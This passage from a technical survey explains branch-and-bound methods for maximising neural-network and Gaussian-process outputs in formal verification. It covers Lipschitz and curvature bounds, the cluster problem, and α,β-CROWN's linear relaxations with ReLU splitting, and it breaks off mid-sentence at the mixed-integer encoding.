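Entesari and colleagues wanted to enclose all the states that a system with a neural network controller can reach. They described the enclosure by how far it extends in several directions. Finding the extent in each direction requires maximizing a weighted sum of outputs over a box, so a single enclosure takes several searches.

The algorithm computes L once per search, with a version of LipSDP that uses the limits of the original box. Because L is valid on the whole box, it is valid on every cell inside it, so bounding a new cell takes only one evaluation of the network. Other branch-and-bound verifiers of the time passed bounds through the network's layers again for each cell, which takes more computation per cell but can give tighter bounds.

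Unlike the loop above, their program splits up to 512 cells per round, starting with the highest upper bounds, and prunes a cell only if its bound is worse than the incumbent, with no allowance for ε. The search stops when the global gap is within the tolerance ε. The proof needs little change. If the cell with the highest bound has a diameter of at most 2ε/L, the global gap is within ε and the search has ended. Every round therefore splits at least one cell larger than this, and there are only finitely many such cells, so the search must stop.

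The paper's main timing experiment uses a double integrator, a simple model of an object whose position and velocity respond to a chosen acceleration. The controller is a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Following the system for five time steps takes 20 searches. The table gives totals for all 20 searches, with times averaged over 100 runs.

| Version | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
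|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 1,100 branches, 0.99 s | 4,300 branches, 1.20 s | 8,800 branches, 1.52 s |
| With refined bounds | 500 branches, 1.06 s | 2,300 branches, 1.57 s | 5,200 branches, 2.38 s |
| Network with a lower Lipschitz constant | 200 branches, 0.95 s | 1,500 branches, 1.06 s | 2,900 branches, 1.23 s |

A tolerance 100 times smaller required eight times as many branches, but the running time rose by only about half. The three running times for the standard search fit a fixed time of about 0.9 seconds plus 0.07 milliseconds per branch, so most of the time probably went into preparation, including calculating the Lipschitz constants, rather than splitting.

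The refined version bounds each cell by dividing it into four and taking the highest of the four bounds. This roughly halved the number of branches but made every run slower, because the extra evaluations took more time than the pruning saved. The version in the last row uses a different network, which Entesari and colleagues trained to have a lower Lipschitz constant. It needed about a third as many branches as the original at the two tighter tolerances. This is consistent with the formula for δ, in which a smaller L lets the search stop at larger cells, although changing the network also changed the function being maximised.

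Two other methods for the same task, ReachLP and ReachSDP, took 0.89 and 2.01 seconds. Neither works to a user-set tolerance. In ReachLipBnB the tolerance applies to each of the 20 searches separately. The enclosure found for one time step becomes the input box for the next, so any looseness accumulates, and the last enclosure may be off by much more than ε.

The other experiments were also small. One enclosed the positions that a robotic arm can reach when each of its two joint angles varies over 60 degrees. It used a network with 50 hidden neurons and searched in up to 60 directions. The largest followed a quadrotor model with six state variables for 12 time steps, starting from a box no more than 0.1 wide in any variable. Entesari and colleagues expected splitting on inputs to be effective mainly when there are few inputs.

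### The same proof for other models

The termination proof applies to any model, including one that isn't a neural network, as long as someone can find valid bounds for it whose gap shrinks as the cell shrinks.

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) applies branch-and-bound to networks without activation functions. These networks multiply intermediate results together, so each output is a polynomial in the inputs. The method checks whether a small change to an image can make a wrong class score higher than the right one. The function g to maximise is the wrong class's score minus the right one's, and the classification is safe if the maximum is below zero.

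Their bound relies on curvature. On a cell where input i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, they add a term to g:

g(z) + α · Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − zᵢ).

The added term is zero at the corners of the cell and positive inside, so the new function is never below g on the cell. If α is large enough, the new function is also concave, so any local maximum is the global maximum and gradient ascent can find it. This maximum is an upper bound for g on the cell. A bound on the second derivatives of g over the whole box gives a value of α that works for every cell inside it.

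The gap shrinks quickly. The product (zᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − zᵢ) is greatest at the middle of the edge, where it equals a quarter of the squared edge length. The whole added term is therefore at most α · diameter² / 4. A search that evaluates g at the peak of the concave function has a gap no larger than that, which gives

δ = 2√(ε/α).

Halving a cell's diameter divides this gap by four but only halves the Lipschitz bound's gap. The termination proof applies unchanged because Abad Rocamora and colleagues also split the widest input range at its midpoint.

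The search provably converges to the global optimum, and the program stops when the gap between its upper and lower bounds reaches 10⁻⁶. It also stops early if it finds a misclassified input or proves that none exists. The pseudocode has a small weakness. If the gap narrows to 10⁻⁶ with zero still between the bounds, the program returns "verified" although the upper bound has not fallen below zero. A "verified" result is therefore a proof only when the maximum is not that close to zero.

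In the experiments, the guarantee of convergence was a poor guide to running time. For a polynomial network of degree 2 on images of handwritten digits, the program settled all 961 correctly classified images at the smallest perturbation, in 1.8 seconds on average. At a perturbation about seven times larger, it left 12 of them undecided after a limit of 60 seconds per query. For a network of degree 8, it certified no images within the time limit, even though convergence is guaranteed for those queries too and attacks had failed on 80 per cent of the images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that errors in the interval calculations accumulate from layer to layer, which makes the bounds very loose for polynomials of high degree.

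A Gaussian process is a different kind of model. For each input it gives the mean and variance of a hidden score, and a classifier converts these into a probability for each class. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, use branch-and-bound to find the highest and lowest class probability over a box. They first bound the mean and the variance on a cell. For two classes and one common way of converting the score, the probability is

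Φ(mean / √(λ⁻² + variance)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and λ a scale factor. This expression rises with the mean. The upper bound therefore uses the highest mean, combined with the lowest variance if that mean is positive and the highest variance if it is negative.

For other conversions, Blaas and colleagues divide the range of the hidden score into N intervals and replace the conversion function on each interval with its highest value there. The function rises from 0 to 1, and they choose the intervals so that it rises by 1/N on each. The replacement therefore adds an error of at most 1/N, which is no more than half the tolerance ε when N = ⌈2/ε⌉. The rest of the gap arises because the mean and variance vary within the cell. Blaas and colleagues assume that both are Lipschitz continuous, so this part also falls below ε/2 once the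 cell's sides are shorter than some length r.

The theorem therefore guarantees that, for any ε above zero, the algorithm gets within ε of the true extremum after finitely many iterations. It proves that a suitable r exists but gives no formula for it, so the user can't calculate the number of steps in advance the way they can with δ = 2ε/L.

Blaas and colleagues timed the search on 50 images of the digits 3 and 8, using a laptop and a tolerance of 0.025. They let between 1 and 10 pixels vary by up to a quarter of the brightness range in either direction. The average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once more than seven pixels could vary. When they halved the permitted change, the search took only a few seconds even with 10 pixels. The running time therefore depends on the width of the box as well as the number of inputs, because a narrower box leaves less to split.

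Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, extend the method to regression and to other types of Gaussian process. With m > 2 classes, dividing the hidden scores requires on the order of 1/εᵐ pieces, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of classes as well as with the number of inputs.

The paper proves that the gap shrinks with the cell's diameter, but its termination argument is incomplete because nothing ensures that the diameters shrink. The program halves the cell along a randomly chosen input instead of its longest edge. With three or more inputs, the probability that a cut leaves any particular input unchanged is at least two-thirds, and each cut turns one cell into two. Without pruning, the number of cells still at full length in that input would therefore grow on average by a third or more per level, and some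 might never become short enough to prune. Cutting the longest edge, or each input in turn, ensures that the diameters shrink and completes the argument.

### Origins

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced branch-and-bound in 1960 for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, which modern solvers still use, drops the whole-number requirement, solves the easier problem to get a bound, and then splits the range of a variable that came out fractional.

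Piyavskii and Shubert independently developed a method for functions of one continuous input with a known Lipschitz constant L, and both had published it by 1972. Each evaluated point xᵢ gives an upper bound on the function, f(xᵢ) + L|x − xᵢ|, whose graph is a V with its tip at that point. The lowest of these bounds at each x forms a sawtooth line above the function. The method evaluates the function under the highest peak, which replaces that tooth with two lower ones, and stops when no tooth rises more than ε above the incumbent. The intervals between evaluated points serve as the cells.

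Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s, removed the need for a Lipschitz constant. It applies each operation in a formula to whole ranges of numbers, which gives a valid bound for any cell. Later optimisers combined these bounds with splitting.

The two properties in the termination proof come from control theory. Balakrishnan, Boyd and Balemi used them in 1991 to compute the worst-case stability of a linear system whose parameters range over a box. Patanè and colleagues cite that paper for their proof, and Entesari and colleagues take the same properties from 2007 lecture notes by Boyd and Jacob Mattingley.

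## When adaptive splitting needs fewer evaluations than a grid

On the example network, branch-and-bound reached a tolerance of 0.01 with 47 evaluations, while the midpoint grid needed 425. Nesterov's worst-case bound shows that branch-and-bound can't save this much on every function, so the saving must depend on the function's shape. It is larger when less of the box has outputs close to the maximum, because the search has to divide those parts finely but can leave the rest in large cells.

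### An integral that counts evaluations

Bachoc and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They study black-box methods that know a Lipschitz constant L. After every query, the method names its best point and gives an error limit, which must hold for every function with constant L that fits the answers so far. The number of evaluations that the best such method needs to guarantee a tolerance ε is nearly proportional to

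∫ dx / (M − f(x) + ε)ⁿ,

where the integral runs over the box, M is the maximum and n is the number of inputs.

The upper bound in this result comes from a branch-and-bound search that always splits the cell with the highest bound, which is never below M. A cell's bound exceeds the output at its centre by at most L times its diameter, so if that output is Δ below M, the search can split the cell only if its diameter is at least Δ/L. The diameter must also be more than ε/L, or the search would already have stopped. Where outputs are about Δ below M, there is therefore room for at most on the order of (L/(Δ + ε))ⁿ split cells per unit of volume. Summing over the box gives Lⁿ times the integral.

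The lower bound applies to every method of this kind, even one that already knows f. If the method leaves a wide enough gap between its queries where outputs are close to M, adding or subtracting a bump in f inside the gap would not change any answer the method has received. The error limit must also hold for these altered functions, so it cannot yet be as small as ε. The altered functions must be no steeper than L, so the theorem assumes that L is strictly greater than the true constant of f, and the lower bound weakens as the two get closer.

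The remaining assumptions are mild. Cells must shrink at a steady rate as the search splits them, their centres must not crowd together, and the input region must not have infinitely sharp corners. Regular halving of a box meets all three conditions. The word "nearly" allows for a factor that grows with log(1/ε) and constants that grow exponentially with n, so the integral predicts how the number of evaluations grows as ε shrinks better than it predicts the number itself. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu had proved the upper bound for the Piyavskii–Shubert method with one input in 1991, and thought that extending it to several inputs would be difficult.

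If L is exactly the true constant, the lower limit can fail. Take a ball of radius 1 and let f be L times the distance from its centre. A method that first queries the centre gets 0, which implies that no output can exceed L. If its second query is at the edge, it gets L and can stop. Two queries are enough, although with two or more inputs the integral for this function grows at least as fast as (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹. This case matters little in practice for black-box models. With a single input, the lower limit holds up to the logarithmic factor even when L is exact, so it applies to the example network with L = 8.5.

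When the tolerance ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the integral for that network rises by 21 per cent, from 2.97 to 3.59. The level-by-level search also needs 21 per cent more evaluations, 57 instead of 47, while the midpoint grid grows from 425 points to 4,250.

### Cones, quadratic peaks and plateaus

Let r be the distance from the maximiser and a a positive constant. The integral is easy to estimate for three simple shapes.

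| Shape of f | M − f(x) | Integral grows like | Increase from ε = 0.01 to 0.0001, four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone-shaped peak | a·r | log(1/ε) | about 2 times |
| Quadratic peak | a·r² | (1/ε)^(n/2) | 10,000 times |
| Constant | 0 | (1/ε)ⁿ | 100 million times |

For a cone, a shell at distance r has a volume proportional to rⁿ⁻¹ times its thickness, and the integrand there is about 1/(a·r)ⁿ. The product is proportional to 1/r times the thickness, so each halving of the distance adds the same amount to the integral. Halvings below a distance of about ε/a add little, which leaves log(1/ε) equal contributions.

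A quadratic peak is much flatter at the top. All inputs within a distance of √(ε/a) have outputs within ε of the maximum. They fill a volume proportional to (ε/a)^(n/2), and the integrand there is about 1/εⁿ, so the number of evaluations grows as (1/ε)^(n/2). On a constant function, the integrand is 1/εⁿ everywhere, so the number grows as fast as it does for a grid. Adaptive splitting needs somewhat more evaluations than the grid, because it also evaluates all the larger cells before splitting them. With L = 8.5 and ε = 0.01, the level-by-level search takes 1,023 evaluations on a constant function of one input, against 425 for the midpoint grid.

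An isolated peak of a ReLU network is usually a cone, because the network is piecewise linear. A smooth function also falls off linearly if its maximum is at a corner of the box and the output drops along every edge from that corner. But a ReLU network that approximates a smooth function has many small linear pieces, and its peak looks quadratic at tolerances too coarse to distinguish them.

### Finding the maximum is not the expensive part

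On a constant function, one evaluation finds a maximiser, but certifying it takes a full grid. This is the extreme case of a wider difference between finding an approximate maximiser and certifying one. Bachoc and colleagues make the difference precise by bounding the number of evaluations for each task with a sum over layers of the box, which group inputs by how far their output is below M. Only the sum for certification includes a term for inputs whose output is within ε of M. On a constant function, every input is in that layer, so this term is the whole sum. On cones and quadratic peaks, the two sums grow at the same rate.

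These sums describe a search that starts without knowledge of f. For a single known function, a method can find the maximum in one evaluation by querying the maximiser, but knowing the maximiser does not reduce certification to one evaluation. Suppose gradient ascent has already found the maximum of the example network, 0.725 at x = 0.65. Starting with that incumbent, the level-by-level search still needs 37 evaluations to prove that no output exceeds 0.735, compared with 47 without it.

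### The cluster problem

A quadratic peak is hard for the Lipschitz bound because many small cells around it resist pruning. Take f(x) = 1 − x² on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, where L = 1, and suppose that the incumbent is already the true maximum of 1. A cell of width w with centre c has the bound

1 − c² + w/2,

and the search can prune it only if c² ≥ w/2 − ε. For ε = 0.0001, about 50 cells survive at a width of 0.0004. For ε = 0.000001, about 500 survive at a width of 0.000004. With four inputs and f(x) = 1 − ‖x‖², the same calculation for ε = 0.0001 gives about 500 million surviving cells at a single width.

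Researchers call this the cluster problem or cluster effect. The survey *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) credits Du and Kearfott with first studying it, for searches with interval bounds. Later work traced it to how fast the bound tightens as cells shrink. A bound has convergence order α if its gap on a cell of radius r is at most a constant times r^α. The Lipschitz bound has order 1, and the survey concludes that overcoming the cluster effect requires a bound of order at least 2.

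The example shows why. The slope at c is −2c and the second derivative is never larger than 2 in size, so another valid bound on the cell is

1 − c² + |2c|·w/2 + w²/4.

Now only cells whose centre is within about 1.2w of the maximiser can survive. At most three cells survive at each width, so the number of evaluations grows only with the number of halvings, which is proportional to log(1/ε). With four inputs, on the order of a hundred cells survive at each width instead of hundreds of millions.

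According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020), the work is polynomial in 1/ε with order 1 and usually a constant times log(1/ε) with order 2. That constant can be very large if the output falls much more slowly in some directions from the peak than in others (a badly conditioned peak), because cells accumulate along the flat directions. With order 3, the work no longer depends on the conditioning once ε is small enough.

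This does not contradict the integral, which still gives (1/ε)^(n/2) for a quadratic peak. Its lower bound on evaluations applies to methods that use no information about f except L and the outputs. A bound on curvature is additional information, because it rules out the narrow bumps that the proof adds between queries.

Dym found a way to use such a limit without computing any slopes. Suppose a cell contains a maximiser x* in the interior of the box. The slope at x* is zero, so if H limits the curvature, the output at the cell's centre c cannot be lower than M by more than H·r²/2. If

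f(c) + H·r²/2

is below the incumbent, the cell therefore cannot contain a maximiser, and the search may prune it. This number is not an upper bound for every cell, since elsewhere the function may climb steeply from the centre, but it excludes the right cells. It has order 2 and takes one evaluation per cell. Dym proves that it is at least as tight as a standard bound that also uses the slope, and reports searches two to seven times faster. A modified version handles maxima on the boundary of the box.

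Another option is αBB, the method behind the concave bound that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used for polynomial networks. Near a well-conditioned interior maximum, the function is already concave, so the bound needs no correction and is exact. If the program solves each concave problem exactly, the search can then end at the exact maximum after finitely many steps, without a tolerance. But each cell needs its own optimisation, which usually takes several evaluations.

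### Curvature bounds for neural networks

Using a neural network's curvature requires a proven limit H on that curvature. ReLU networks have no such limit, because their slope jumps. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) therefore uses smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. The norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, limits the curvature in every direction.

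For each layer of the network, their calculation multiplies the square of a Lipschitz constant, from the input to that layer, by a limit on how strongly the layer's curvature can affect the output. The sum of these products over all layers is a valid H. The Lipschitz constants come from a method that splits each activation function into a straight line and a remainder and bounds the two separately. This method uses only matrix products and norms, so it scales to larger networks than LipSDP does, and it never gives a worse constant than multiplying the layers' norms. In a two-layer example, it lowers the constant only slightly, from 6.22 to 6.09, and no choice of lines gets below 5.96.

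On a ball of radius r around c, with ∇f(c) the vector of slopes at c, the two available bounds are

f(c) + L·r and f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·r + H·r²/2.

The bound with curvature is lower whenever r is less than 2(L − ‖∇f(c)‖)/H. On larger cells, the quadratic term dominates and the Lipschitz bound is lower. Sharifi and Fazlyab combine the two bounds in a branch-and-bound search over the inputs. This search can reach any positive tolerance.

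Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) bound one more derivative in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of a system. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory, which proves that the system approaches the target. Here disturbances act on the system, so the proof only shows that it ends up close to the target. Wei and colleagues train V and the controller together, constraining the weights so that each network has a Lipschitz constant chosen in advance. This makes the networks less flexible but keeps the limits on their higher derivatives small. For the usual types of layer, the limit on curvature grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the limit on third derivatives grows with the square of that number.

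For a cell with midpoint c and a vector v of half-widths, their three upper bounds, converted to maximisation, are

- zeroth-order: f(c) + L·‖v‖
- first-order: f(c) + |∇f(c)|·v + ½H·‖v‖²
- second-order: f(c) + |∇f(c)|·v + ½vᵀ|∇²f(c)|v + (T/6)·‖v‖²·‖v‖₁

where T limits the third derivatives, ‖v‖ is the Euclidean norm and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the half-widths. The program uses the lowest bound that applies. These names count derivatives, so they do not match the convergence orders. The zeroth-order bound has convergence order 1, and the first-order bound has order 2. The second-order bound also has only order 2, because it takes absolute values of the curvatures and so charges for downward curvature as if it were upward. Its advantage is that it uses the actual curvature at the midpoint instead of a limit for the whole network.

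### What the theorems guarantee

Let κ be the ratio of the box's longest edge to its shortest, or 2 if that ratio is smaller. Theorem 3 of Wei and colleagues states that a search with the zeroth-order bound evaluates at most on the order of

(√n · L · κ / 2ε)ⁿ · volume

cells. The exponent of 1/ε is n, the same as for a grid. For a cube, κ = 2, and the expression is 2ⁿ times the size of the midpoint grid with the same L in Euclidean distance. The guarantee for the adaptive method is therefore worse than the one for the grid, because the proof assumes that the search never prunes anything.

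Theorem 4 covers the first-order bound and gives

(n · H · κ² / 4ε)^(n/2) · volume.

The exponent halves because the gap on a cell now shrinks with the square of its diameter, so cells can stay much larger. For a unit cube with four inputs, L = H = 1 and ε = 0.001, the midpoint grid has 10¹² points, Theorem 3 gives 1.6 × 10¹³ and Theorem 4 gives 1.6 × 10⁷.

This gain comes entirely from the bound. Theorem 4 also assumes no pruning, so a uniform grid that computed the slope at every point and used the same H would have a guarantee with the same exponent. A fair comparison of adaptive splitting with a grid therefore gives both methods the same information about the function. The benefit of pruning appears only in the integral or in measured running times.

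### Verification times on six systems

Wei and colleagues compared their search with dReal on six control systems, with four random seeds each. dReal is a solver that decides whether formulas over real numbers have a solution, and control researchers often use it for Lyapunov functions. It uses only zeroth-order information and runs only on a CPU. The table gives average times for checking two conditions on a two-layer V: V is positive away from the target, and V decreases despite the disturbance.

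| System (inputs) | Positive: dReal | Positive: search, CPU | Positive: search, GPU | Decrease: dReal | Decrease: search, CPU | Decrease: search, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 0.06 s | 0.03 s | 0.31 s | about 989 s | 0.79 s | 0.71 s |
| Unicycle (2) | 0.10 s | 0.02 s | 0.31 s | 3.8 s | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system (3) | 33 s | 0.04 s | 0.34 s | about 107 s | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
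| Cartpole (4) | over 1 h | 0.57 s | 0.35 s | over 4 h | 89 s | 13 s |
| Quadrotor (6) | over 1 h | 6.9 s | 0.79 s | over 6 h | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm (8) | over 1 h | 153 s | 9.1 s | over 12 h | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

In the CPU columns, which give the fairer comparison with dReal, the search is faster in every row where both finished. The two approximate entries make dReal look faster than it was. It ran for more than an hour in two of the four pendulum runs and three of the four runs on the third-order system.

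Running the same program with and without the extra bounds isolates their effect. On the GPU, checking the pendulum's decrease condition took 0.17 seconds with only the zeroth-order bound and 0.71 seconds with all the bounds. The pendulum has only two inputs, so there are few cells to save, and computing the extra derivatives takes more time than it saves. With four inputs, the full version is faster. It took 0.35 and 13 seconds on the two cartpole conditions, neither of which the zeroth-order search finished in four hours. For the robot arm, the full version proved in under eight seconds that a small ball around the target is inside the certified region, while the zeroth-order search took five hours.

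The decrease condition is much slower to check than the positivity condition, probably in part because of its bound's convergence order. Wei and colleagues clip the controller's commands at their limits, so the function to be maximised has kinks. They expand only the smooth parts of this function, and the bound still contains terms that shrink only in proportion to the cell's diameter. The bound therefore has convergence order 1, and Theorem 4 does not apply to it.

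The program only tests a threshold, so it prunes every cell where the condition provably holds and never has to locate the maximum. Like Abad Rocamora and colleagues' program, it also reports success when the gap falls to the tolerance while the upper bound is still above zero. That result proves only that any violation is no larger than the tolerance.

### Cost per cell, memory and parallel work

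Using fewer cells saves time only if handling a cell doesn't take too much more work than evaluating a grid point. In the example, the level-by-level search uses about a ninth of the grid's evaluations, so it would take more total work than the grid if handling a cell took more than about nine times the work of evaluating a grid point. With the centre bound, each cell takes one evaluation plus a little bookkeeping. Bachoc and colleagues note that a heap, a data structure that keeps the highest bound on top, limits this bookkeeping to the order of N log N steps for N evaluations. The Piyavskii–Shubert method chooses better points to evaluate, but with several inputs it has to solve a global optimisation problem before each evaluation.

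Bounds that use derivatives require more computation per cell. In the method of Wei and colleagues, the first-order bound requires on the order of n times as much as the zeroth-order bound, and the second-order bound n² times as much, where n is the number of inputs. For the robot arm's eight inputs, those factors are 8 and 64. They grow polynomially with n, whereas the number of cells saved can grow exponentially, which fits the reversal between the pendulum and the cartpole.

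A grid program stores only its best output and the input that produced it. Branch-and-bound stores every open cell, with two limits per input and an upper bound. For eight inputs in double precision that is 136 bytes per cell, so a billion open cells would fill 136 gigabytes. Always splitting the most recently created cell reduces the list to about one waiting cell per level of depth. The search still terminates, but it may split cells that it would have pruned with a better incumbent, and the global upper bound can stay high until late in the run.

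A grid is also much easier to run in parallel. In the example, 425 processors could evaluate all the points at once. The level-by-level search needs ten rounds however many processors it has, because each round depends on the pruning in the one before, and its first three rounds contain only one, two and four cells. In the table, the GPU took ten times as long as the CPU on the pendulum's positivity condition, because there were too few cells to use it fully, but it was 17 times faster than the CPU on the robot arm's.

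## Bounds computed from a network's weights, and exact answers for ReLU networks

Nesterov's lower bound of (L/2ε)ⁿ evaluations holds because the function could have a bump between the queries. It does not apply to a method that uses the network's weights, because the weights determine the function everywhere. On the left half of the example's box, [0, 0.5], three of the four ReLUs are off, so the network equals 0.5x, which proves without any evaluations that its maximum there is 0.25. With L = 8.5, the centre bound for the same cell is 2.25. If the weights that form the peak were a hundred times larger, L would be 800.5 and the centre bound would be about 200. The bound from the weights would still be 0.25, because the peak lies outside this cell.

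### Interval bounds

Interval bounds make this reasoning a routine calculation that starts with the lower and upper limits of each input and computes limits for every later number in the network. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of the values with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights, and the lower limit uses the reverse. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output. One pass takes only a few times as long as evaluating the network once.

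On the cell [0.75, 1], this gives an upper bound of

0.5 × 1 + 8 × 0.40 − 16 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.30 = 4.5.

The true maximum on that cell is 0.5. The bound is so loose because it uses x = 1 in the positive terms and x = 0.75 in the negative one, although x has the same value in all four terms. The centre bound with L = 32.5, the constant from adding up the weights, is also 4.5. Neither calculation accounts for the cancellation between positive and negative weights.

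### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the cancellation by carrying linear functions of the input through the calculation instead of plain numbers. All four ReLUs are active throughout [0.75, 1], so each one just passes on its input, and the network is

0.5x + 8(x − 0.60) − 16(x − 0.65) + 8(x − 0.70) = 0.5x.

The largest value of 0.5x on the cell is 0.5, which is exact.

A ReLU is undecided on a cell if its input z can be negative or positive there. Let l < 0 < u be the limits of z. The graph of the ReLU then lies inside a triangle. Its lower sides are the lines 0 and z, and its upper side is the line

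u(z − l) / (u − l),

which joins the ends of the graph. A single linear lower bound can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1. The upper line is never more than (u − l)/4 above the ReLU, so the error shrinks as the cell does. Both properties needed for termination therefore hold, and a search with these bounds reaches any positive tolerance in finitely many steps. The same is true of interval bounds.

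Networks with several layers need a way to combine these lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the method that the verifier α,β-CROWN uses. For an upper bound, it works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each undecided ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
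3. Replace the input of each ReLU with the weighted sum that the previous layer feeds into it.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b that is never below the output on the cell. It reaches its maximum over a box when each xᵢ is at its upper limit if aᵢ is positive and at its lower limit if aᵢ is negative, so no search is needed.

The calculation takes about as long as computing a gradient, but it needs the limits l and u for every ReLU in the hidden layers. Interval bounds can supply them, but running the same backward calculation from each hidden ReLU gives tighter limits.

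### Tuning the lower line

The choice of α can matter a great deal. On the whole box [0, 1], three of the example's ReLUs are undecided, and the one with weight −16 needs a lower line. The linear bound is then

f(x) ≤ (6.1 − 16α)x + 10.4α.

With α = 0, the line's maximum over the box is 6.1, the same as the interval bound. With α = 1, it is 10.4. The best choice is α ≈ 0.381, which makes the line flat and gives 3.965. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α with gradient steps. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop tuning at any time.

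A linear program can keep both lower sides of the triangle instead of choosing one line between them. On this box it gives the same bound, 3.965, and places the maximum of the relaxed problem at x = 0.65. The network's output there, 0.725, is the best possible incumbent, and the search finds it in the first cell. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) obtain some of their incumbents this way in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. A search that starts with this incumbent and halves the input needs to bound nine cells.

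| Cell | Undecided ReLUs | Interval bound | Linear bound, best α | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 3 | 6.100 | 3.965 | 0.725 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| [0.5, 1] | 3 | 6.100 | 2.005 | 0.725 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 3 | 1.975 | 1.285 | 0.725 |
| [0.75, 1] | 0 | 4.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| [0.5, 0.625] | 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| [0.625, 0.75] | 2 | 1.975 | 0.805 | 0.725 |
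| [0.625, 0.6875] | 1 | 1.044 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| [0.6875, 0.75] | 1 | 1.375 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

After the last two cells, no remaining bound exceeds 0.725, so the gap is zero. The search with the centre bound took 47 evaluations to reach a tolerance of 0.01 and could never have closed the gap completely.

The program has to recompute the limits l and u for each new cell. If it kept the lines from [0, 1], the bound on [0.5, 1] would remain 3.965 instead of falling to 2.005. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing the relaxation also gave much tighter bounds on small cells in trained networks, especially deeper ones.

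### Splitting on a ReLU

Halving the input does not always lead to an exact answer. If several ReLUs switch at the maximiser, for example, they may stay undecided in every cell around it, however small. A ReLU split removes this uncertainty by creating two subproblems. One requires z ≤ 0 and sets the ReLU's output to zero, and the other requires z ≥ 0 and sets the output to z. Neither subproblem needs a relaxation for that ReLU.

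Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a single linear function on the remaining region. A linear program then finds the exact maximum there and an input that attains it, so the search can prune the region even with ε = 0. Each split fixes at least one ReLU, so for a network with N ReLUs the search checks at most 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. This limit doesn't depend on a tolerance or a Lipschitz constant. The search therefore always ends, and it returns the exact maximum apart from rounding errors.

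The example has 16 patterns, but most of them require contradictory conditions, such as x being both below 0.60 and above 0.65. Only four patterns apply to more than a single point of the box. They correspond to the network's four linear pieces, whose maxima are 0.3, 0.725, 0.725 and 0.5.

Pruning can let the search finish without checking all four patterns. If the search splits ReLU(x − 0.65) first, it divides the box at 0.65, and the linear bound is exactly 0.725 on both sides. The search then ends after computing three bounds, including the one for the whole box. Splitting ReLU(x − 0.60) first leaves a part with a bound of 1.025, and splitting ReLU(x − 0.70) first leaves one with a bound of 1.068, so either choice requires another split.

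In larger networks, splitting ReLUs in a poor order can produce many times more subproblems. Most programs use a fixed rule to choose the next ReLU. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the next split from the current state of the search. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it reduced the average verification time by 6 to 56 per cent compared with existing rules.

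### How β-CROWN includes the split

A ReLU split adds a condition that the closed formula for a box does not include. On the piece from 0.60 to 0.65, the example network equals 8.5x − 4.8. The formula would maximise this line over the whole box [0, 1] and return 3.7, although the correct maximum on the piece is 0.725. A program could shrink the box if there were only one input, but with several inputs the condition z ≤ 0 usually cuts the box at an angle, leaving a region that is not a box.

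A linear programming solver can handle such conditions, but solving a linear program for each of many thousands of subproblems is slow. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include them in the backward calculation instead. For the piece above, the condition is x ≤ 0.65, and the bound becomes

8.5x − 4.8 + β(0.65 − x), with β ≥ 0.

The added term is never negative where the condition holds, so the new line is still an upper bound there. With β = 8.5 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.725, the exact maximum.

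Each split ReLU has its own β, which the program tunes together with the α values. As with α, tuning can stop at any point, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. A graphics processor can do the calculation for many subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues report that their search was up to a thousand times faster than searches based on linear programs. When they also tuned the bounds for the hidden layers, their bounds were generally tighter than those of typical linear-programming verifiers.

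α,β-CROWN combines these parts in order of cost. According to Li and colleagues, a typical run starts with gradient steps from many starting points to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds over the whole box, and it starts to split only if that pass is inconclusive.

The program can also work as an optimiser, taking gradient steps in each cell to find good incumbents. It stops when it reaches its time or step limit, so the value it returns is close to the true maximum only if the remaining gap is small.

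The backward calculation also works for other operations, such as products, sines and the activation function tanh, as long as each one can be bounded above and below by linear functions. A control engineer can therefore bound a formula that combines a network with the physics of the system it controls. Such formulas do not consist of finitely many linear pieces, so a search on them generally needs a positive tolerance.

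### The mixed-integer encoding

A general-purpose solver can also do the case distinctions. For each undecided ReLU with input y and output z, the encoding that Bunel and colleagues use introduces a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

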